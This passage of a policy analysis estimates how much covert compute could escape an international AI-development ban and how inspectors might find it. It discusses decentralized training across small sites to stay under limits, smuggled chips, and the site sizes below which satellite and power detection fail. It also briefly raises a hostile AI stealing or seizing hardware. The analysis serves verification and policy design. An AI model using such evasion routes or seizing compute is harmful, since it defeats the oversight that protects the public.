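In April 2026 MIRI added a second limit, so a cluster now also counts if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Memory determines how large a model a site can hold. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site could stay under the first limit and still train a large model. With less memory, a covert project has to either train a small model for much longer than is efficient or split a larger one between sites and lose compute to the compression this requires.

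MIRI's announcement said that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. The full report, which Rahman published in May, keeps the fivefold figure but puts the extra cost at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The announcement also claimed to have closed the loophole, whereas the report states that the change does not make evasion impossible.

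The larger number of sites probably matters more than the cost, because it gives the authorities more chances to find the network. MIRI and Rahman describe several ways they could do so:

- **Tracking chips.** Governments would locate most existing AI chips when the agreement began and follow them afterwards. A scattered network wastes compute and so needs more chips than a data centre would, which makes it harder to supply from the few that governments missed.
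- **Whistleblowers.** Hundreds or thousands of sites need many people to install and maintain them, and any of those people could report the project. Rahman suggests paying them, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does when it gives informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties.
- **Inspections at short notice.** Evidence from one site could expose the others. Newer training methods keep working when some sites drop out, so Rahman advises coordinating inspections across the whole suspected network.
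- **Financial investigation.** A large network would cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and auditors could look for purchases on that scale.

Rahman expects little from monitoring internet traffic and considers limits on everyone's bandwidth politically unacceptable. The other ratings depend on whether a private group or a state is hiding the network. Against private groups, Rahman rates whistleblower programmes and a chip registry that verifies location as highly effective. Against a state, Rahman rates the registry medium, whistleblower programmes low, and none of the recommended measures above medium. If these judgements are right, most of the secret networks that survive will belong to governments.

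### How much unmonitored compute decentralization adds

Decentralized training lets an actor combine chips that would attract attention if they were all in one place. The actor still has to obtain the chips, but the total amount of hardware it can hide becomes more important than the size of the largest site it can hide.

In Rahman's simulations, every site stays within MIRI's original limit and the project runs for about two years. The hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $31 million, and the model would be as good as one from an efficient data-centre run of 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about 18 times the 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP that a single site with 16 H100s performs in two years, on the assumptions used earlier. Spending $3.8 billion would bring the equivalent of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 58 times as much as the single site. The larger network costs over 120 times as much as the smaller one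 but provides only about three times the effective compute, because most of the extra compute goes into training small models for far longer than is useful.

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, an 18-fold increase in unmonitored compute shortens the life of a limit by about 2.6 years, and a 58-fold increase shortens it by 3.7. These are large reductions for a limit that would otherwise last eight years. The inefficiency of scattered sites offers only modest protection. The $31 million network wastes about three quarters of its compute, which sets it back by only 1.3 years. For a project with a fixed budget, the 50% rise in costs from MIRI's amendment adds about four months to that delay.

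These figures are uncertain. Rahman's simulator is based on experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters. It extrapolates from these to models up to 300 times larger and to 250 times as many copies. It also assumes that the project has all the high-quality text it needs and stays hidden for two years. On the other hand, better methods could reduce the losses.

The losses are also much smaller if the sites can be larger. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), which uses the same simulator, finds that dividing a run among several sites barely changes the compute required unless the sites are numerous, short of memory and poorly connected. A state that can hide a few medium-sized data centres could therefore combine them with little extra compute. A private group limited to fewer than 16 H100s per site would find it much harder to get beyond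 about 10^25 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what the largest models of 2026 probably used.

The simulations cover only pre-training, which needs the most communication. Transformer notes that reinforcement learning requires fewer updates between chips, so if it comes to dominate training, companies may not need huge sites or new fibre links. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, cautioned that reinforcement learning is less well understood than pre-training. If most of a dangerous system's abilities came from reinforcement learning, a network of small sites would waste less of its compute than these estimates suggest.

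## Brain-like approaches that might need little compute

Every estimate so far starts from the compute that today's language models need and projects how fast that amount will fall. These estimates would matter much less if someone found a different kind of AI that needed little compute from the start. The human brain suggests that this is possible, since it runs on about 20 watts and learns to speak from far fewer words than a language model is trained on. Brain-like AI is a hypothetical system that would learn in a similar way. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute who hopes nobody builds it soon, argues that almost anyone could afford to train it.

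### Byrnes's argument

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) treats the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, as a single learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. In this view, the algorithm begins in a random state and gains its knowledge from experience. The instructions for building the cortex have to fit in the human genome, which holds less than a gigabyte of data. For readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform, Byrnes makes the same argument about the whole brain. The brain's design also fits in the genome and changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets.

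If the algorithm is fairly simple, someone can find it by studying the brain or invent it independently. Byrnes admits that decades of work and billions of dollars haven't achieved this. Dozens of theories of the cortex contradict one another, and the simulations based on them are only toy models. He guesses that the new method will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever developers add to them. In his view, nearly all their capability comes from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to the level of existing human knowledge but not far beyond it.

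He guesses that a human-level AI running at human speed would need about one gaming graphics card, for training as well as for use. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what language models used in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a thousandth of that would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks, which is fewer than the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft agreement would let anyone own without registering.

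Byrnes expects that once the method is known, tens of thousands of actors around the world will be able to train a superintelligence. Knowing the location of every large data centre would help governments only slightly. They would also have little warning, because he thinks the step from the method's first impressive result to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of research or less, and two years at most.

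A small genome means that the brain's recipe is short, but carrying it out could still take an enormous amount of computation, so the gaming-card figure doesn't follow from the size of the genome. One commenter on the essay notes that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model too. Byrnes bases the figure on his own views about what the brain computes. He keeps some of his ideas about the algorithm private because he thinks the world isn't ready for it, so outsiders can check only part of his reasoning.

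His claim about language models matters less for compute restrictions than for his own forecast. A restriction that stops all large training runs could still fail to prevent superintelligence if brain-like AI can reach it with the compute that remains, whether or not language models would have reached it first.

### What a childhood would cost

In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation the brain does. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each synapse receives a signal 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, and imitating what it does with each signal might take 1 to 100 FLOP. Multiplying these ranges together gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought 10^15 would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software.

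An 18-year childhood lasts about 5.7 × 10^8 seconds. The table shows how much computation a brain would perform in that time and how long 16 H100s running at 35% of their peak speed would take to match it.

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Computation in 18 years (FLOP) | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5.7 × 10^21 | 12 days |
| 10^15 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 3.2 years |
| 10^17 | 5.7 × 10^25 | 320 years |

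Byrnes's figures are near the low end. Ten H100s running for two weeks at the same 35% utilization perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP. At the high end, a childhood of learning would take nearly six times the EU threshold, which no small group could afford. That is still only about a twentieth of what the largest training runs of 2026 probably used. If the brain is a fair guide, language models already use more compute than human-level learning requires.

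The range describes the work of a finished brain, however, so it doesn't establish how much compute training would take. A developer's first working software might be a thousand times less efficient than the brain. A child also starts with a way of learning and a set of rewards that evolution tuned over hundreds of millions of years. Developers would have to find those settings by copying the brain or by trial and error. If that took a hundred full training runs of 2 × 10^22 FLOP each, the total would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 11 years on 16 H100s.

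Training also takes less time because a machine needs no sleep and many copies can gather experience at once. Byrnes assumes that these advantages, together with faster hardware, would let an AI learn more than 100 times as fast as a child. Learning in two weeks what takes a child 18 years would be about 470 times as fast.

Memory might be a tighter limit than speed. Storing one byte for each of 10^14 synapses takes 100,000 gigabytes, which is the combined memory of 1,250 H100s. That is nearly 80 times the memory limit that MIRI added to its draft agreement, and a good gaming card has only about 32 gigabytes. Byrnes can be right only if what a brain has learned fits into a tiny fraction of the space its synapses seem to need.

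### Why nobody has found it yet

One common objection, which Byrnes associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that someone would already have found a much more powerful method if one existed, because it would be worth a fortune. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear long after they first became possible, but he offers a few exceptions, including wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin. He also mentions the theory of cause and effect in statistics, which confused experts for decades until Judea Pearl and others gave it a simple framework.

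Byrnes also gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that remained unproven despite a $1 million prize. He argued that this didn't mean the proof had to be intricate, since many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to find. Similarly, a simple core of intelligence could exist but not yet have been found.

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. It is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Its 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code that humans had written before (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, after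 dozens of people had compiled it and several independent programs had checked it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

For now, this example counts more against Byrnes's view than for it. He can point out that a problem which had defeated experts for 167 years was solved suddenly, but the known proof is inelegant and immensely long, and finding it took one of the large models he expects something simpler to replace. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version people could read ran to more than 250,000 pages. A short proof may still exist.

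His better reply is the example of the brain. Nobody knows whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof, but brains clearly do learn, and nobody can yet explain how. This shows that there is something left to discover, but not that a small group will discover it soon.

### Whether language models get there first

Byrnes did not defend his claim about language models in the essay and said that it would soon be clear whether he was right. By early 2026 he had refined the claim, saying in an interview that "plateau" was the wrong word for his view because language models would keep improving in some respects, as chess programs do. He also admitted that he would probably not have predicted how capable they had become.

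Humans started with no textbooks and built up language, mathematics and technology over thousands of years, with each idea resting on earlier ones. Byrnes still doubted that millions of language models sealed in a box for as long could do the same. A model can hold new ideas in its context window, the text it can take in at once, but most of its knowledge is in its parameters, which stay fixed while it works, whereas a brain changes its connections as it learns. For example, he guessed that a coding model would be worse than he was at an unusual programming language he had spent a year inventing in private.

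Mathematical results from 2026 count against at least part of this. In August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. One was about how fast a family of Ramsey numbers grows. (Ramsey numbers measure how large a structure must be before some pattern becomes unavoidable.) Gowers (2026), a leading mathematician, says in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that he had not necessarily expected to see this problem solved in his lifetime. He also rejects the idea that language models can only find counterexamples. At the time he still thought that they were not better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics, because if they were, they would have produced many more results, given their speed.

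The Riemann proof followed three months later. No human text contained it, so simple imitation can't explain it. It is also far too long for a model to take in at once, so the work must have built on results stored outside the model. That looks something like the accumulation Byrnes thought language models couldn't manage. He could answer that a human steered the work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and how Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. He could also answer that nobody yet has a readable account of the proof, so it may consist of new concepts or of a vast amount of work with old ones.

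Results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests learning in unfamiliar environments, also suggest that keeping notes can make up for much of the learning that fixed parameters prevent. The test puts an AI system into interactive environments without instructions, and the system has to work out the goal and the rules. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. But the environments are small, and Byrnes's claim is about fields of knowledge that take months or years to build.

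In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), published two weeks after the Riemann proof, Byrnes still argues that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. It probably is different, but his prediction that language models will never reach superintelligence looks much weaker than it did in 2025. If that prediction is wrong, large training runs are themselves dangerous, and restricting compute would address an important risk even if brain-like AI remains possible.

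Some people who expect a new kind of AI think language models will invent it. Byrnes disagrees and expects them to remain useful tools, much like a good software library. He adds that he wouldn't much care if they did invent it, because he worries about the period after the discovery. But who makes the discovery matters for a compute restriction. If it takes thousands of AI researchers running on large clusters, then limiting hardware delays brain-like AI along with other kinds. This scenario has become easier to believe since November. However, a small group could still use open-weight models it had already downloaded for the same search.

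### Whether the first version would need a large cluster

Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements to language models favoured large training runs. If the same were true of brain-like AI, small groups would benefit last. Byrnes rejects the comparison in a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026. He argues that the long series of improvements to language models comes from their reliance on huge amounts of data and compute, a reliance that brain-like AI wouldn't share.

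In the most detailed reply to the essay, a commenter argues that developers usually get a new method working badly before they get it working well. This argument doesn't depend on language models. An early version of brain-like AI might need 1,000 times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and companies with large clusters could run it anyway. They could also combine it with language models, or train it to imitate human text as well as to learn by itself. The commenter therefore expects AI running on a big cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

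A first version that needed a thousand times Byrnes's figure would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. If efficiency then tripled every year, the requirement would take more than six years to fall to 2 × 10^22, or three years if efficiency rose tenfold a year. Regulators would therefore have years of warning. But a strict cap would prevent anyone from legally building the large, inefficient version, so the first working system might appear only once the method needed little enough compute for many others to copy it.

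Byrnes replies that a gradual approach requires some obstacle that is slow to remove, and he can't think of one. Neuroscientists have published about 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, and he expects developers to look up the remaining tricks quickly once someone understands the broad outline. The commenter finds this possible but unlikely.

They also disagree about the distance from human level to superintelligence. Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself board games, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and little more to pass it. The commenter estimates from the related program AlphaGo Zero that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. If that held for brain-like AI, the two-week run on ten H100s would instead take between 14 months and 11 years. To finish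 sooner, a project would need hundreds or thousands of chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

Byrnes describes superintelligence partly as something like a million fast copies of a brilliant mind working together. Ten H100s are about as fast as 100 gaming cards, so by his estimate they could run about 100 copies at human speed. The rest would need other hardware, which he suggests the AI could steal. This is a reason to secure data centres as well as count them.

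### What small systems can do so far

Nobody has built anything close to the system Byrnes describes, but several research groups have obtained surprising results with very little compute. Most test their systems on ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of a transformation and has to apply it to a new grid.

The best-known brain-inspired example is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released in 2025. It has two linked modules, one slow and one fast, modelled loosely on the different speeds at which brain regions work. With only 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples, it scored 40% on the first version of ARC-AGI. The organisation behind the test then measured 32% on hidden puzzles and found that the model did nearly as well when an ordinary Transformer of the same size replaced the brain-inspired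 design. Most of the benefit came from letting the model revise its answer repeatedly. A Samsung laboratory later built a simpler successor without the brain analogy, the Tiny Recursive Model, which did slightly better with 7 million parameters, scoring about 45% on the first version and 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes AlexNot, a system built on ideas from cognitive science that uses no neural network. AlexNot looks for the shortest program that reproduces the examples in a puzzle, improving candidate programs through variation and selection. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, taking 30 seconds on an ordinary processor and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. Case and Danger say this is on a par with the top three entries in the 2025 contest, at less than a five-thousandth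 of the cost. When they combined AlexNot with the neural network that won that contest, the combined system scored 31.53%.

Some kinds of reasoning evidently need very little compute, but these systems are specialised. AlexNot relies on pattern-matchers that its designers wrote for such puzzles, and it scored 13.33% on public puzzles that anyone can study, while contest scores come from hidden ones. The small neural networks have to train on the puzzles themselves. None of these systems can hold a conversation or learn new subjects from experience as a child does. Case and Danger call their system a proof of concept and don't recommend a return to AI without neural networks.

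The results are also weak evidence against Byrnes's view. He expects brain-like AI to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so his view is consistent with almost any result short of success. A regulator who took it seriously would have trouble deciding which of hundreds of small research projects to worry about.

### How restrictions could favour low-compute methods

Restricting compute can change both which developers keep competing and which methods they work on. If large training runs become illegal or expensive, investors and researchers have more reason to look for methods that don't need them.

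Byrnes thinks that campaigns against AI already have a mild effect of this kind. Much of their message concerns language models, and researchers who want to replace language models with something more powerful can agree with it. Many of these researchers describe their work in safety-sounding terms such as controllability, robustness or interpretability. Byrnes believes that most are sincere but mistaken. Case and Danger similarly argue that systems like theirs could improve security and keep power from concentrating, because people can read their reasoning and run them on ordinary hardware. Those are real advantages in a puzzle solver, but the ability to run on ordinary hardware would make a superintelligence impossible to govern.

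François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, has said that OpenAI set back progress towards human-level AI by five to ten years, partly because language models drew attention away from everything else. If he is right, restricting language models would reduce that distraction and could lead researchers to develop other methods sooner.

The argument compares two routes to a dangerous system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without a restriction there is a 60% chance that large language models become dangerous first and a 5% chance that brain-like AI does. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 0.3 in the first case and 0.9 in the second, because brain-like AI would arrive suddenly and leave little time for testing. The total risk is

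0.60 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.225.

If a restriction cuts the 60% to 10%, that route adds only 0.03 to the total risk. The total is then lower than before unless the chance of brain-like AI rises above about 22%, more than four times its original value. If both kinds of AI were equally dangerous, at 0.3, that chance would have to rise above 55%.

As with covert projects, the extra time alone makes some increase likely, even if no researcher changes fields. It is hard to say how much redirected money would add. The method would already be worth an enormous amount to whoever found it, and decades of well-funded research have not produced it, so a lack of ideas may be limiting progress more than a lack of money. Redirected talent could matter more, because language-model companies employ many of the world's best AI researchers, and a ban would leave many of them looking for other work.

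China offers a partial test of whether limiting compute pushes developers towards brain-like approaches. Under American export controls, its leading developers have become very good at training language models cheaply, and they have not abandoned them for something brain-like. But export controls only made large training runs harder, and companies could still profit from improving a method that worked. A compute cap low enough to make language models commercially useless would push developers much harder towards alternatives.

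The wording of a restriction affects how strongly it pushes developers toward methods that need less compute. A rule that forbids only training runs above a certain size implies that anything smaller is acceptable, whereas a rule against building superintelligence by any method gives developers no legal reason to switch. Inspectors could hardly enforce the broader rule against someone with ten chips, and Byrnes considers it hopeless to regulate researchers who play with toy models and publish the results. The broader rule could still influence universities, investors and large companies, which mostly obey the law and supply most of the money. Governments would also make the problem worse if they funded low-compute alternatives to language models on the assumption that whatever uses less compute is safer.

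## How large a covert project could be

If Byrnes is right that ten H100s can train a superintelligence, counting hidden chips is pointless, because almost anyone could own ten. For systems more like today's language models, the count matters a great deal because it determines U, the compute an actor can use without the authorities noticing. The earlier calculations used 16 and 1,000 H100s as example values of U, but a state might hide far more.

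### Estimates of hidden hardware

A member of the MIRI team that drafted the agreement to halt AI development guesses that 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but says nobody knows. The guess assumes that governments fear superintelligence enough to accept intrusive inspections. Inspectors would then find the vast majority of existing chips and effectively all new ones. The hidden stock would shrink as chips wore out, but the team knows of no good estimate of how long that takes.

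*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence until 2040. The group modeled how much hardware China could hold back if it began preparing a year in advance and the United States enforced the rules competently. The 80% confidence interval was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, and the median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. These figures don't account for the chance that someone discovers the project after it starts, and they are uncertain enough that members of the group disagreed about them.

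The median is three times MIRI's upper figure, mostly because it is for a later date. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, ten times as many as manufacturers had sold through 2025. MIRI's range is 0.05% to 2.5% of the 2025 stock, so the two estimates largely overlap as shares of the world's hardware. If the hidden share stays the same, an agreement that starts three years later leaves about ten times as much hidden hardware.

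A third approach gives a rough upper limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from Epoch AI's ownership data, which trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to particular companies. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Most of those probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has asked about their chips.

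A state could spread its hidden chips across several sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judges that a state could probably hide clusters of 5,000 AI chips if it already had the chips. The paper therefore recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for data centres.

### What has already escaped export controls

Smuggling in violation of American export controls shows how many chips can be smuggled past a government that is trying to stop them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

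Epoch AI estimated how much compute has been smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips alleged to have been smuggled in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. The biggest unknown is the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch AI assumed was about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed to range from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of sellers by the volume each one handles, which gave 700,000.

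The two figures are close, which is mildly reassuring, but they share some evidence and much of it is thin. The method for the Chinese side came largely from the Washington think tank CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces and called its stock figures patchy and probably unreliable.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a lower total of 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. These estimates depend heavily on what evidence happens to become public. ChinaTalk first put smuggling in 2025 at 240,000 H100-equivalents. It raised that to 312,000 because of one case, in which American prosecutors accused people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of chips. More evidence has appeared since. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia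 in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports.

Epoch AI's median for smuggled chips is higher than the most MIRI's author expects to escape an international agreement. But the smuggling figures indicate how many chips can escape when the Chinese government doesn't help with enforcement, and MIRI's guess assumes that the American and Chinese governments both help. Smuggled chips are hidden from the American government but not necessarily from the Chinese one, since selling them inside China is legal. A Chinese government that joined an agreement in good faith could find and declare many of them. If it wanted a covert project of its own, it would have a large stock of chips that don't appear in American records.

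### What hidden chips could train

An H100 running for a year at 35% of its peak speed performs about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. The table applies this to the estimates above and compares the results with 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, the forum estimate for the largest training runs of 2026.

| H100-equivalents | Basis | One-year run (FLOP) | Relative to the largest runs of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | One cluster that a state could probably hide | 5.5 × 10^25 | 1/24 |
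| 10,000 | MIRI, low end | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1/12 |
| 500,000 | MIRI, high end | 5.5 × 10^27 | 4 times |
| 660,000 | Epoch AI, chips smuggled to China | 7.3 × 10^27 | 6 times |
| 1,500,000 | AI Futures Project, median | 1.7 × 10^28 | 13 times |

These are upper limits, reached only if the project puts every chip into a single training run. A real project would also need compute for experiments, and it would lose some efficiency if it had to spread its chips over many small sites. If only a fifth of the compute went into the final run, a project with 10,000 H100s could train a model on the scale of GPT-4, and one with 500,000 could still nearly match the largest runs of 2026.

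MIRI's range spans a factor of 50, but if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, that changes the result of the formula for how long a limit lasts by only about three and a half years. If a dangerous system needs 10^28 FLOP today, a project with 10,000 H100s would have to wait about four years for the requirement to fall far enough, and one with 500,000 would have to wait about six months. If the system needs 10^30 FLOP, the waits are about eight years and five years.

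Hidden chips can also run the finished system. One H100 is roughly as fast as a human brain, by Carlsmith's central estimate. If someone found software as efficient as the brain, 500,000 hidden chips could run the equivalent of half a million people, or 5,000 people thinking a hundred times faster than normal.

### Far behind the legal frontier, but ahead of today's models

In one branch of the AI Futures Project's scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents. Legal AI research uses about half of the world's 200 million, or 200 times as many. The covert project could still do a training run four times as large as the biggest of 2026. Whether that makes it a serious threat depends on the kind of danger being considered.

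Some dangers depend on the gap between the covert project and everyone else. Hacking is one, where defenders with stronger models can repair flaws first, and military planning is another, at least where the stronger AI wins. In these cases, a project 200 times smaller than the legal effort may not matter much, and it will probably fall further behind. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate, a hidden stock that began as 3% of it and did not grow would fall to 0.2% after three years.

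Other dangers depend on what the covert system can do, regardless of how capable legally developed systems are. If nobody can control an AI above a certain level, a covert project that reaches that level is dangerous even if its share of total compute is falling. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, then after three years the same hidden chips can do work that would take 27 times as many chips today. Even if a tenth of the chips failed each year, the gain would be about 20-fold.

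The gap between legal developers and a covert project also depends on the type of restriction. The AI Futures Project would let legal developers keep adding compute in monitored data centres, which would keep them well ahead of any covert project. MIRI's draft agreement would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A covert project with only 10,000 H100s could then use about 110 times as much compute as any new legal model. It would still start behind existing models, which people could keep using. But a project with 500,000 H100s could overtake them within a year, and legal developers would not be allowed to build anything to match it.

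It is still unclear whether restricting AI hardware is safer than continuing to build it. In a world with 200 million AI chips and many robots, a hostile system would have a lot of hardware to seize, and a covert project might need only a few per cent of it. In a world that had stopped building such hardware, even a very capable system would first have to build its own factories and data centres, and other governments would have a good chance of noticing.

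According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the AI Futures Project calculates that a covert project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Some readers found this hard to believe, because in the same scenario an unrestricted race produces superintelligence in 2030. The group replies that compute is a main driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. A delay of this size is plausible if, for example, research speed rises with the square root of compute. A 200-fold disadvantage would then make research 14 times slower, so one remaining year of work would take 14 years. The delay would be shorter if researchers could make up for missing compute more easily than that, or if the covert project could copy legal developers' methods. Because of the risk of copying, the group's plan tries to get most of its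 progress from larger training runs instead of better algorithms.

### How inspectors would look for hidden hardware

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping the misuse of chips that inspectors already monitor, keeping track of new chips, and finding old, undeclared chips. The first two don't become fundamentally harder as dangerous systems need less compute, because inspectors can deal with each known chip individually and new chips come from only a few firms. Finding undeclared chips does become harder, but inspectors would have to do it only once, when an agreement began, if they kept track of every chip made afterwards.

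Investigators looking for a covert project could start with sales records, which show who bought the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a data centre also needs many other specialised components, whose suppliers keep records too. Satellite images can reveal the cooling equipment, and electricity records can reveal a heavy load that hardly varies between day and night. Intelligence agencies can watch likely organisations and individuals. Inspectors can visit suspicious sites, interview staff and offer protection to whistleblowers.

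These methods work well on large sites, and some work from the outside. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a data centre in Nebraska with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of power for its computers. Epoch AI worked this out largely from satellite images, regulatory filings and a model of the site's cooling equipment, though Google was not trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site half this size would be difficult, but they don't rule it out.

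### Where the methods fail

The table follows Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of smaller sites. It assumes that the owners make no special effort to hide them.

| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power (megawatts) | From above | In electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | Large cooling plant, unusual for a building of this size | One of roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres at least this large |
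| 1,000 | 1 | Cooling like that of a hotel or hospital | One of between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres |
| 100 | 0.1 | Nothing distinctive | Similar to millions of ordinary businesses |

The satellite detection limit of about 10,000 H100s comes mainly from one study. Researcher Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those published. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the result shows what is possible at 10 megawatts but does not establish the smallest detectable site.

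The limit will also rise as chips need less power for the same computing capacity. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents in late 2028 on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts each, compared with 1.2 today. At that efficiency, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only about 4 megawatts, and a site at the 10-megawatt line would have about 23,000. A project confined to older chips would not benefit from this.

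Some methods also depend on help from the country under suspicion. Satellites can photograph any country without its permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace, and electricity records have to come from its power companies. Vibration sensors have to be close to the building, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion about a site but not to search a country. Inspectors likewise need a reason to choose a particular site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand an inspection anywhere in another member state at short notice, but no member has ever done so.

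How much these limits matter depends on how low governments set the cap on training runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list the caps in four proposals for an international agreement. Two set the cap at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25, and MIRI's draft at 10^24. Running for a year at 35% of peak speed, about 90,000 H100s would reach the highest cap, 900 would reach the middle one, and 90 would reach MIRI's. Satellites and electricity records could probably expose a single site that broke the highest cap, but they would be little use against one that broke only the lower caps. A government that lowers the cap to keep up with better algorithms would therefore soon have to rely on other evidence.

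Most of that evidence would come from people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects whistleblowers and records of who has handled each chip to remain useful even when a project uses fairly small clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), MIRI's draft, notes that inspectors could interview any of the researchers, operators, cooling technicians and hardware sellers involved in a data centre. Scher puts whistleblowers first among eight ways to find covert projects, ahead of intelligence gathering, interviews and search warrants. He suggests offering whistleblowers money, as well as asylum for them and their families. His model is an American financial whistleblower programme that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

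A smaller project is also less likely to be exposed by a whistleblower, though this chance falls more gradually with size. Suppose each person who knows about a project independently has a 0.1% chance of reporting it each year. With 5,000 people, the chance that at least one reports it within a year is over 99%. With 50 people, it is about 5%, rising to 22% over five years. The 0.1% is invented, and the true figure would depend on the rewards, the penalties and how many staff believed in the project.

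At the small end, Scher considers clusters of about eight H100s effectively undetectable. In a year, such a cluster performs about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 15,000 times less than the largest training runs of 2026 probably used. If efficiency triples each year, a capability that takes 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP today would come within the cluster's reach in a little under nine years.

Astral Codex Ten concludes that once academic hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, no agreement between governments that distrust each other can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* said that if American and Chinese officials both learned of a very efficient way to build superintelligence, either government could use it without the other knowing. The deal would then last only if each was frightened enough to refuse even when sure of not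 being caught.

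## Who continues when development is forbidden

Hidden chips are dangerous only if someone is willing to break the law to use them. Critics of bans assume that some people will do so, and that they will be the least careful developers. Scher sorts possible violators into three groups: secret state programmes, established companies that generally obey the law, and rogue academics or other researchers with few resources. These groups need very different amounts of compute, people, money and secrecy, so a ban would not affect them equally.

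### What each group would need

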